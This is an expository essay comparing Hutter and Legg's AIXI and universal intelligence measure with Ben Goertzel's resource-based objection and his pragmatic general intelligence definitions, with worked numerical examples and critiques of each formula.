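# Ben Goertzel's objections to AIXI and his definition of pragmatic general intelligence

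## What AIXI is and how it defines intelligence

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, first described it in 2000. He and Shane Legg, his doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the model into a general measure of machine intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who designed the open-source architecture OpenCog, wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of problems, including ones its designers didn't anticipate. He accepts Hutter and Legg's mathematics but doubts that it is much use for building AGI, because AGI has to run on real machines and AIXI assumes unlimited computation.

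The two sides disagree about what AIXI is useful for as an ideal, but neither regards it as a design to build. Legg (2008) wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that the theory had served mainly as a tool for studying very intelligent machines mathematically, and that efforts to scale it down had produced no practical algorithm that the mainstream had adopted. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report whose authors include both Hutter and Legg, still call practical algorithms that scale "elusive".

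### The agent, the environment and the prior

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment responds with an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a maze, a stock market or a chess opponent. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles.

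In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the loop with a coin game. In each cycle, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but it may be zero or two if they are biased. The player has to start guessing without knowing which kind of coins these are, but a good player will notice a bias after some rounds and switch.

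An agent that knew how probable each observation and reward was after each action could calculate the best course. Without that knowledge, it needs a prior, a set of weights on the possible environments before any evidence comes in. AIXI takes its prior from Ray Solomonoff's work on the theory of prediction in the 1960s. The prior rests on Kolmogorov complexity. Given a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, the complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes the machine print x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

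Programs can also compute how an environment responds to actions, so environments have complexities too. The universal prior gives an environment of complexity K the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but a certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers, and its next value is 58. The prior favors "add two each time" over the polynomial because it has the shorter program.

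*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) restates a strong result that Solomonoff proved in favour of this choice. If the data come from any computable probability distribution μ, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff's predictor, added up over an infinite future, total at most about 0.35·K(μ) plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. The result applies to passive prediction, and Hutter concedes that no comparable bound holds for agents whose actions change what happens next.

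### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is the universal machine, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the sequence of observations and rewards that q produces in response to the actions a₁…aₘ. The final sum includes only programs whose output matches both the history so far and one imagined future, and each contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)). (Summing over programs this way matches the weights 2^(−K) up to a constant factor, since the shortest programs dominate.) AIXI learns only by dropping programs that the history contradicts.

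The bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating max and Σ signs describe a search through possible futures, in order of time. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each max chooses the agent's best action. A chess program searches in much the same way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of averaging over possible replies. The "arg max" at the front picks out the first action of the best plan.

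In a toy example, an agent has two buttons, and only two programs could describe its environment. Program A is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for the left button and 0 for the right. Program B is 3 bits long and gives 0.5 for the left button and 1 for the right. (Real programs would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so A has probability 2/3 and B has probability 1/3. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.5 for the left button and about 0.33 for the right, so the agent presses left.

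With a lifetime of three cycles, the agent instead starts by pressing right, which reveals which program is running. If it is B, the agent collects 1 in each cycle; if it is A, the agent gets nothing in the first cycle and 0.5 in each of the other two. The expected total is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1, or about 1.67, compared with 1.5 for the best plan that starts on the left. The agent explores without an exploration bonus because the information raises its expected reward in the last two cycles by more than pressing right lowers it in the first.

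If the agent has exactly two cycles left, both plans are worth 1. Now add a program C, 12 bits long, which behaves like A for four cycles and then starts giving a reward of 1 for pressing the right button. C's weight is only 1/4096, but it behaves the same as A over two cycles, so its weight adds to A's and breaks the tie in favor of the left button. The real AIXI has to consider infinitely many such programs.

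### Why no computer can run AIXI

Kolmogorov complexity is already uncomputable. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints x, one has to know which shorter programs will eventually print x and which will run forever, and no general procedure can determine this.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give a short proof that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, it would be possible to write an environment containing a copy of that program. This environment gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the copy predicts, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. It is computable, so the universal prior gives it some positive weight w. AIXI acts as the copy predicts, receives no reward, and learns to expect none, until its expected reward falls below w. Yet deviating would be worth at least w, because an environment with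 that weight would then give the full reward. AIXI would therefore be choosing the worse action, which contradicts its definition.

Some uncomputable quantities are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of answers that settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI with a finite lifetime as limit-computable. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter had originally defined it, is not, partly because it is harder to establish that two actions are exactly equal in value than to find the better of two unequal ones. Leike and Hutter recovered limit-computability by changing the definition of value and accepting an agent that always comes within a small margin of the best. This result matters to the dispute with Goertzel because they hold that an ideal that cannot be approached in this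 way is useless as a guide to practical research.

### AIXItl, the computable version

Hutter's 2007 paper also describes AIXItl, an agent that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. These programs are policies, or rules for acting, whereas the programs in AIXI's formula are models of the environment.

Hutter first considered a simpler approach, restricting the universal prior to environments within the two bounds and then planning as AIXI does. But the resulting agent is only guaranteed to match agents that plan by brute force, and a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly. AIXItl therefore runs programs that already encode policies and chooses among them. Because the true expected reward of each policy is uncomputable, AIXItl ranks them using an estimate w of future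 reward, which each program must output along with its action.

A worthless program could output an enormous w, so Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof, in a fixed system of formal logic, that its w never exceeds the program's true expected reward for any history.

Before the first cycle, AIXItl goes through every string of some chosen length P, reads each one as a possible proof, and keeps the programs with valid proofs that are no longer than l. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs on the history so far, sets w to zero for any that fail to answer within t steps, and takes the action of the program with the highest w. The program with the highest w can change from one cycle to the next.

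There can be 2^l programs, so each cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps. For one-kilobyte programs, 2^l is about 10^2408, which is why Goertzel considers AIXItl useless in practice. The search for proofs happens once and adds on the order of P²·2^P steps, and P is typically much larger than l.

Hutter's optimality theorem compares AIXItl with every program that stays within the bounds l and t and has a proof, of length at most P, that it never overestimates its expected reward. In every cycle and after every history, AIXItl's estimate w is at least as high as that of any such program. Because no admitted estimate exceeds the true value, w is a guaranteed minimum for AIXItl's expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter's rough summary is that if any computable solution to the problems of AI exists, AIXItl is one.

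The gloss is stronger than the theorem. The theorem compares estimates, and a program may act very well without being able to justify its actions by a high w. Hutter acknowledges this, though he doubts that good decisions are ever made without some kind of justification. A neural network that plays superb Go, for example, has no obvious way to supply a provable estimate except zero, which would never win the vote. Hutter also notes that some programs with valid estimates may have no proof short enough to find, and that a winning program has to continue whatever strategy its predecessor began, which is awkward in the middle of a chess game. The theorem also allows AIXItl t·2^l steps per cycle but its rivals only t.

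### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and looked for what they had in common. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. This cap keeps the totals finite without requiring a discount rate for future rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ. The universal intelligence Υ (upsilon) of an agent is its expected reward summed over all these environments, with simpler ones given more weight.

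The measure favors agents that do well across many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a high V in one environment of small weight and a very low V everywhere else, so its Υ is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. They are content with this ranking because they set out to measure general ability.

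AIXI has the highest Υ of any agent because Υ is expected reward under the universal prior, which is what AIXI is defined to maximise. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent. Anyone who wants to call AIXI the most intelligent possible agent first has to defend Υ as a definition of intelligence.

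Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that it earns the most reward on average under this prior, not the most in every environment. The prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a perverse choice can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

Υ is uncomputable, like AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, and they keep this definition even though any actual test can check for only some regularities.

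### Goertzel's 1993 definition

Fourteen years earlier, in his book *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), Goertzel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. His later essay *Intelligence, Mind* explains that, other things being equal, a system is more intelligent the greater the total complexity of the goals it can achieve and the greater the complexity of the environments in which it achieves them. In *intelligence*, a mailing-list post, Goertzel (2002) added that a mathematical account of complexity would make the definition rigorous. But he noted that such accounts tend to rest on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines" and do not translate easily into an IQ test.

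This is close to Legg and Hutter's aim, and they thought so too. They list Goertzel's definition in their survey and presume that he saw no serious conflict with theirs, because he had claimed that an AI system he was developing could, with enough resources, do arbitrarily well on the ordering that Υ is based on.

But Goertzel's definition gives more weight to more complex environments, while Υ gives them exponentially less. Legg and Hutter have an argument for their approach, because a complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one. They imagine an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so success in it is no evidence of intelligence. Goertzel can answer that he also asks for complex goals, and a goal that every action achieves is hardly complex. That answer depends on treating goals as separate from environments, whereas in Υ the goal is implicit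 in what the environment rewards.

Neither definition accounts for the computing resources an agent uses. An agent that needs a billion years of computation for each move gets the same Υ as one that makes the same moves in a second, and Goertzel's 1993 wording doesn't distinguish them either.

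## Goertzel's resource objection and the replies of Hutter and Legg

Goertzel's main objection to AIXI is about these missing resources. He made it in November 2002 on a mailing list for AGI researchers, after another member asked what infinite computing power had to do with general intelligence. Goertzel called Hutter's work "highly significant" even as he objected. Hutter keeps part of the exchange on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*.

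### The argument of 2002

Goertzel's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Take any definition on which intelligence means maximizing some quantity while interacting with an environment. His own definition, achieving complex goals in complex environments, has this form.
2. For any such quantity, AIXI is a recipe for a program that is intelligent by that definition, though the program may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor.
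3. AIXItl removes the infinities. It matches any program up to a chosen length, apart from a constant factor and an additive constant.
4. Those constants hide a search through every program of that length, so AIXItl is not a good way to create an AGI.
5. If the definition is right, creating AGI is therefore basically a problem of using space and time efficiently.

Goertzel implied, but did not state, that the theory shows where the difficulty lies without reducing it, because it does not help with efficiency. He added that his own work was about getting a reasonable degree of intelligence from a reasonable amount of memory and time.

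Step 2 slightly overstates what AIXI can do. AIXI maximizes a reward it receives from a computable environment, so a program must be able to calculate that reward. Goertzel had based his own measure of complexity on algorithmic information theory, whose central quantity, K(x), is uncomputable. Goertzel (2021) is more careful in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, where he credits AIXI with solving the problem for computable rewards in computable environments. This correction doesn't affect the objection, which is about steps 3 to 5.

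Goertzel also gave an example of how little a result about unlimited computation implies for real machines. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that minds depend on non-computable processes in quantum gravity. Goertzel strongly doubted this, but he pointed out that Hutter's theorems can't rule out a weaker version, in which an ordinary computer could be intelligent in principle but only a quantum-gravity computer could be intelligent within the space and time available in the universe.

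The member he was answering thought that a well-designed system could tune itself to the problems it regularly met, as people do. Goertzel agreed but added that any finite system can solve only "a zero percentage" of the problems that mathematics can formulate. "You can't solve a twenty-pound problem with a ten-pound AGI program," he said, adapting a saying of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

The zero comes from counting every problem equally. Under the universal prior, a finite number of simple environments carry almost all of the weight, so a finite agent, such as an extremely large lookup table, could come very close to AIXI's score while failing in infinitely many environments. How much those failures matter depends on which environments one cares about.

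Goertzel took up that question in a later post, where he wrote that there is a general theory of what AGI is, but "it's just not very useful". To make it useful, one would have to specify particular classes of goals and environments, such as getting good grades at online universities. Even then, he didn't expect definitions to bring AGI much closer, though they might help people avoid some conceptual traps.

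### What the search would cost

The constant in step 4 doesn't grow as the agent lives longer, but it grows very fast with program length. There are 2^200, or about 1.6×10^60, strings of 200 bits, which is the length of 25 characters of plain text. The largest supercomputers carry out about 10^18 single operations per second. Even a computer that could run 10^18 of these strings as whole programs every second would take about 1.6×10^42 seconds to make one pass through them all. The universe is about 4×10^17 seconds old, so one pass would take about 4×10^24 times its present age, and AIXItl may need a pass in every cycle.

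Faster hardware barely helps, because doubling the speed allows programs only one bit longer. If the same computer had been running since the Big Bang, it could have finished a single pass through programs of about 118 bits, or less than 15 bytes. AIXItl runs only the programs that have passed its proof check, but searching for the proofs takes even more computation.

Another participant in the exchange on Hutter's site thought the problem was less serious than it looks. He wrote that in practice the exponent could be small enough for human-level AGI on silicon, but he offered this as his own estimate and gave no calculation. For AIXItl as Hutter defined it, the estimate would require a human-level agent to fit into a few bytes.

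Hutter doesn't dispute the amount of computation required. In his 2007 chapter, he calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large" and concedes that a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy environments.

### How Goertzel, Hutter and Legg worked together

Goertzel knew both men. Legg had worked for him in the late 1990s at Webmind, his AI company in New York, before starting a doctorate with Hutter. In *Ben Goertzel* (2020), an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goertzel recalled that the term AGI came out of a book he began editing around 2001. He had asked Legg, Hutter, Peter Voss, Pei Wang and others for chapters, and his working title was "Real AI". He recalled that either Legg or Voss proposed "artificial general intelligence" during an email discussion about a better title. In a 2002 list post, he had credited Legg. A researcher named Mark Gubrud later told Goertzel that he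 had used the term in 1997.

The book appeared in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, and includes a long chapter by Hutter on AIXI. Goertzel and Hutter then edited the proceedings of the AGI-09 conference with Pascal Hitzler. Goertzel presented his own formal definitions of intelligence at the next conference, AGI-10, in Lugano, where Legg had written his thesis.

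Despite these direct dealings, the three mostly published their positions on the resource objection without replying to one another. The excerpt on Hutter's site includes no reply from him. Ford, in *AI in Society*, lists Goertzel and Hutter on a 2017 panel in Melbourne, held alongside the AGI-17 conference, but its advertised subject was ethics, safety, industry and governance. The arguments below answer Goertzel in substance, though Hutter and Legg addressed them to AI researchers in general.

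### Hutter's case for starting without limits

Hutter first argues that unlimited computing power wouldn't make AI trivial. In the 2007 chapter, he observes that perfect chess would become easy, because a computer could search the whole game by brute force, but driving a car would still be hard, because nobody has defined the problem precisely enough for a computer to start searching. AIXI is meant to supply the missing definition for AI as a whole.

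Hutter therefore advises solving the unbounded problem first and then approximating the solution, according to notes on several of his recorded talks posted by a member of the AGI list who signs as Jan. Only after that might one attempt a theory of intelligence under limited resources. According to the notes, Hutter also answered more briefly that he was "not smart enough" to come up with such a theory himself.

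Hutter's chapter illustrates the disagreement with RSA encryption, which uses a public number n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. The instructions for doing so are short (factor n, then decrypt), so AIXI would need very little experience to learn to decrypt RSA. Carrying them out is extremely slow, however, and Hutter admits that no practical amount of setup time would let AIXItl find the factors. He regards separating how much data an agent needs from how much computation it needs as one of the key insights behind the theory. For Goertzel, this separation leaves out computation, the part of the problem he has to solve.

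Goertzel and Hutter agree about what AIXI accomplishes. Hutter writes that he has reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", which is nearly step 5 of Goertzel's argument. He calls this a nontrivial result but concedes that it isn't a practical solution. He has not changed his mind since. According to the summary of a talk he gave in Adelaide, published by AIML (2025), the theory reduces the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones.

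The reduction is progress only if the computational problem is easier to work on than the original one. Two precedents support Hutter. Minimax, the ideal of perfect play by exhaustive search, gave chess programmers something definite to approximate, and their programs do so very well even though nobody can search the game to the end. Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction likewise has a practical descendant in the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between statistical models. Hutter suggested in 2012 that truly intelligent machines might arrive when top-down work of this kind meets the bottom-up work of people who improve existing algorithms.

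Hutter wrote in 2007 that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task", but he suggested searching for programs and proofs more cleverly than by listing them all. He mentioned genetic algorithms and advanced theorem provers, which are closely related to the methods Goertzel uses in OpenCog. He also agreed that a practical system should have special-purpose algorithms from the start. These were suggestions for research, and in 2007 he had no algorithm that was both efficient and universal.

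### Legg's concession

A year later, Legg listed eight attempts to scale AIXI down, four that originated with AIXI and four from closely related theory. He found that none came close to the power of the original, and in the preface to his thesis he called them "a mere shadow" of it.

One of the four was Legg's own chapter on a learning rule derived by Hutter. Standard reinforcement learning methods have a learning rate that someone must tune by hand, and Hutter's rule replaces it with a formula. Legg tested the rule in a "windy gridworld" of 7 by 10 squares, where an agent must reach a goal while gusts push it off course. No matter how he tuned Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm, he could not get its final discounted reward above 5.0. The version with Hutter's rule easily beat this, although each step took about 1.7 times as long. The rule is a useful improvement to an existing method, but this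 test used a very small problem.

Legg also asked whether people had not yet found the right way to scale AIXI down, or whether a more fundamental obstacle existed. Part of his answer resembles a rigorous version of Goertzel's ten-pound program. No computable algorithm can learn to predict every computable sequence. An algorithm that can predict all sequences up to a moderate level of complexity must itself be complex, and at some point Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such algorithms.

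Many of the theoretical problems disappear if the sequences are ones that a computer can generate within a limited time. Legg concluded that researchers should aim for this narrower class, but he said that how to describe it, let alone learn it efficiently, was an open problem. He guessed that a breakthrough was more likely to come from somebody first finding a powerful algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequences efficiently, after which theorists could work out what class of sequences it suits. Hutter, by contrast, recommended starting with the ideal.

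### Monte Carlo AIXI

The most successful attempt came soon afterwards, in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built what they described as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI by dividing its formula into planning and learning and replacing each part with one that was practical to compute.

A full search of possible futures is feasible only for very short plans. With 4 actions and 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, there are 64 possibilities per cycle and about 10^18 futures over ten cycles. Monte Carlo tree search samples a small number of these futures, mostly trying actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried. Its estimates approach the true values as the samples accumulate. The agent also updates its beliefs inside each imagined future, so, like AIXI, it explores when the information is valuable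 enough.

For learning, Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, looking further back in some situations than in others, up to a limit of D bits. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all such trees, giving simpler ones more weight. With D = 10 there are more than 2^512 trees, far more than the number of programs in the 200-bit example. Yet the method needs only about ten updates for each new bit, because the trees share branches and it never has to list them.

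This answers the complaint about enumeration, but it works because suffix trees share parts in a regular way that arbitrary programs don't. Restricting the mixture to suffix trees also weakens the learning guarantee. AIXI's predictions converge in every computable environment, whereas a mixture over a smaller class is only sure to predict well if the class contains a good model of the environment. A suffix tree of depth D can't use anything that happened more than D bits ago, and Hutter named long-term memory among the extensions the agent most needed.

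The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, a partially observable version of Pacman and several smaller problems by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter plotted its average reward on seven problems, over up to a million cycles, against the best possible score. Veness and colleagues called the results encouraging. In 2012 Hutter went further, writing that they were "finally muting" the criticism that his work was only a theory.

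The results refute the simplest form of that criticism, since a program derived from AIXI's formula ran and learned. But Goertzel had instead argued that full generality requires so much computation that all the work remains to be done, and Monte Carlo AIXI became feasible to run by giving up most of that generality.

Hutter also wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games, and he thought a variant of Monte Carlo AIXI might manage it. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported a single algorithm that had learned to play 49 Atari games. They included Legg, as well as Joel Veness and David Silver, who had both worked on the Monte Carlo paper. But their algorithm trained a deep neural network to estimate the value of each action and did not approximate AIXI. This is some evidence for Goertzel's view of how much the formula helps in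 practice.

### Newer universal agents and Goertzel's verdict

Theorists have since looked for universal agents that learn more like practical systems do. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes one, Self-AIXI, which avoids AIXI's exhaustive search through possible futures. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, raises the weight of those that correctly predict its own actions, and gradually improves its estimates of the reward each action will bring.

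Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go further with AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally takes a random one. Kim and Lee prove that, under certain conditions, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behavior. An earlier theorem rules out this guarantee for any agent that never acts at random, including AIXI.

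The main condition is that the predictors AIQI considers include the correct one. This is hard to arrange, because the correct prediction depends on what AIQI itself will do later. Kim and Lee's general solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which can consult the same device. No ordinary computer can implement one, so although AIQI doesn't search through possible futures, its learning is no more feasible than AIXI's. The theorems also describe only what happens as experience grows without limit, so they don't bound how long the agent takes to become good. Kim and Lee ran experiments with a computable approximation, but they also note that learning without a model was already the dominant approach in practical reinforcement learning before this theory.

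*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) still calls practical approximations of AIXI a key area of interest and cites the Monte Carlo agent as its example.

In 2021, Goertzel named Hutter and his students as the best example of deriving practical systems from a general theory, and thought that another researcher, Arthur Franz, had perhaps gone furthest in linking the two. But he said Monte Carlo AIXI and its relatives had "not thoroughly or richly connected" with practical AI. The newer agents give him little reason to change that view.

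By then Goertzel had also found a use for AIXItl as a way to think about practical AGI. He wrote that it is "completely infeasible" to implement, but that one can think of a practical AGI algorithm as doing something similar, with heuristic search in place of brute force. Hutter had also suggested cleverer search, but he hoped to keep the agent universal. Goertzel's heuristics only have to work well, on average, for the rewards and environments that a particular agent is concerned with, so he has to specify which rewards and environments those are.

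## Pragmatic general intelligence: the definitions and how they behave

Goertzel left that choice open in the three formal measures he presented at the AGI-10 conference in March 2010. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) starts from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, Υ. Goertzel wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialized to particular environments and goals.

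### Replacing the universal prior

In *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (2013), a book about the design behind OpenCog, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller build the main definition in two steps. They first replace the universal prior with any probability distribution ν (nu) over environments. They then separate goals from environments. In Υ, the environment only gives the agent rewards. In the new definition, it also gives the agent a goal g, and a function attached to that goal sets the reward for each possible history of actions and observations. The agent may have to work out the goal from experience.

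In the notation of Goertzel's 2021 review, the pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π is

Π(π) = Σ(μ, g, T) ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, |T|) · V(π, μ, g, T)

ν(μ) is the probability of environment μ. γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, so making tea can count for more in a kitchen than in a forest. T is an interval of time during which the agent has the goal, and |T| is its length. τ is 1 if that length is a sensible one for judging the goal and 0 if it isn't. Ten minutes is sensible for making tea, but a tenth of a second is not. V is the total reward that the agent can expect during T. Goertzel calls a combination of environment, goal and interval a context.

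Suppose a generalist robot scores 0.5 at everything, while a specialist scores 0.9 on household tasks and 0.1 on everything else. (Each context here has a single interval, and V runs from 0 to 1.) If household tasks have 90% of the weight, the specialist's Π is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which beats the generalist's 0.5. If they have 1% of the weight, the specialist's Π falls to 0.108, even though its abilities are the same. The two robots tie when household tasks have exactly half the weight.

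Goertzel presents Π as a formal version of his 1993 phrase, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", with ν and γ as the measure of complexity. But the formula gives complex goals more weight only if γ is chosen to do so. If ν and γ are both universal priors, Π reduces to universal intelligence, which gives most of the weight to simple environments.

Π can also be infinite, because it adds up scores over every interval of a suitable length without giving later intervals less weight. Υ avoids this because its rewards are capped. Goertzel restricts the definition of Π to cases where the sum converges. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that they lost the proof of convergence when they gave up the universal prior, and they describe this part of their theory as "fairly speculative". Goertzel also admitted that he had proved no deep theorems about his measures.

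Changing the prior does not solve AIXI's computational problem. For any ν and γ, a version of AIXI designed around them would have the highest possible Π but would be just as impossible to build as the original.

Goertzel and colleagues expect that the original AIXI would also do well, because with enough experience it would infer which environments and goals it was facing. But they say it might score far lower than an agent designed around ν and γ if early rewards count for much more than late ones. A well-chosen prior therefore reduces the experience an agent needs. It also lets an agent that uses little computation score well if the agent suits the contexts that matter, but using less computation does not itself raise Π. Goertzel's 2002 objection was about the amount of computation required, which only his second measure takes into account.

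### Dividing by resources

Efficient pragmatic general intelligence divides each achievement by what the agent spent on it:

Π_Eff(π) = Σ(μ, g, T, Q) ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, |T|) · (η(Q) / Q) · V(π, μ, g, T)

Q is the amount of computing resources, with time, memory and energy lumped together in one positive number. η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units in the given context. Goertzel makes it a probability because an agent that acts partly at random may use different amounts on different occasions. (His 2021 wording of the definition writes ν for the distribution over goals as well, but the formula correctly has γ.)

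This measure reverses the ranking. AIXI would need an infinite Q, so its score is effectively zero. AIXItl scores barely higher, because its Q includes the factor 2^l.

Division also penalizes capable agents. An agent that achieves 0.1 using 1 unit of computational resources scores 0.1, while one that achieves 0.9 using 100 units scores 0.009. The first agent is rated about eleven times as intelligent, although almost any patient would prefer the second if the task were diagnosing a rare disease.

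The formula also behaves oddly because it averages 1/Q separately from the achievement. An agent that always uses 100 units and always succeeds, with V = 1, scores 0.01. If it instead gives up immediately half the time, using 1 unit and earning no reward, V drops to 0.5 but the average of 1/Q rises to 0.505. Its score rises to about 0.25, making it 25 times as "intelligent" for refusing half its work. Dividing each run's reward by the units used in that run, then averaging, would lower the score to 0.005. This repair is easy, but it doesn't solve the problem of failures that use few resources.

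Legg and Hutter had argued in 2007 against including resources in the definition at all. They were discussing definitions by Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, both of which mention limited resources. They observed that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used, and argued that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. The first point is a fair objection to Π_Eff. The second works for real machines, because a slow agent misses its chance to act. In Legg and Hutter's own model, however, the environment waits until the agent chooses an action, so slowness never reduces its reward.

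By 2021 Goertzel had suggested treating low use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives alongside achievement, instead of dividing by resource use. One agent then clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Neither the failure that used few resources nor the success that used many beats the other, but both beat an agent that achieved 0.1 with a resource use of 100. This avoids the absurd ranking because it leaves the two unranked, so anyone choosing between them must still decide how much resource use an achievement justifies. Goertzel seems comfortable with that, since he argues in the same review that people should not understand or engineer real general intelligences as maximizers of a single quantity.

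### Intellectual breadth

The third measure is meant to separate general AI from narrow AI. It begins with an agent's efficiency in one context, which Goertzel writes as χ (chi):

χ(μ, g, T) = Σ(Q) (η(Q) / Q) · V(π, μ, g, T)

Multiplying χ by the context's weight, ν · γ · τ, and dividing by the total over all contexts gives P, the share of the agent's overall competence that lies in that context. Intellectual breadth is the entropy of these shares:

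H = −Σ P · log P

Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread. It is zero if one context has everything and highest if all contexts have equal shares.

With four equally weighted contexts, an agent that achieves 0.1 in each, always using one unit of computational resources, has a quarter of its competence in each context. Its breadth is therefore 2 bits, the maximum, even though it performs poorly in all of them. A second agent uses the same resources but achieves 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the other three. It does at least as well as the first agent in every context, but its breadth is only about 1.2 bits because three quarters of its competence is in one context.

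Goertzel can accept this result. He describes breadth as largely independent of how capable a system is, so the breadth figure is meaningful only alongside Π or Π_Eff. Unequal weights are a bigger problem. Suppose household tasks form one context with 90% of the weight, and everything else forms another. An agent with equal skill in both has a breadth of about 0.47 bits. An agent that scores 0.1 on household tasks and 0.9 on the rest has equal shares, so it gets the full 1 bit because it is bad at the common tasks. Taking the entropy of χ alone, without the weights, would avoid this, but some weighting is hard to avoid when there are infinitely many contexts.

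### Estimating the measures

No one can test a person or a robot in every environment to which ν gives some weight. Goertzel and colleagues say their measures are still partly in "fantasy-land" for this reason, and because real agents spend most of their time doing things other than pursuing numerical rewards.

They considered adding up what an agent has achieved in its life. That would require separating the agent's contribution from that of its circumstances, which means asking what would have happened without the agent. Since this already involves hypothetical situations, they propose using them openly. An observer watches the real agent X in its one real environment and builds a model that predicts X's behavior. The estimate of X's Π is the model's Π, calculated over all the environments and goals that X never met.

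The estimate depends on the choice of observer. Goertzel and colleagues score each candidate observer by multiplying its prior plausibility by how well it predicts X and agents similar to X, with the most similar agents counting most. The observer with the highest score supplies the model. If the agents are programs, the distance between two of them can be measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

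The approach is weakest where it infers performance in all other environments from behavior in one. Watching a dishwashing robot for a year might support two models equally well, one of a machine that could learn to cook and one of a machine that could not. Both models predict the same dishwashing, but their values of Π are very different. Only the observers' prior plausibility distribution can decide between them, and the book leaves that distribution as an assumption. The book acknowledges that the approach may seem artificial but reports finding no better one.

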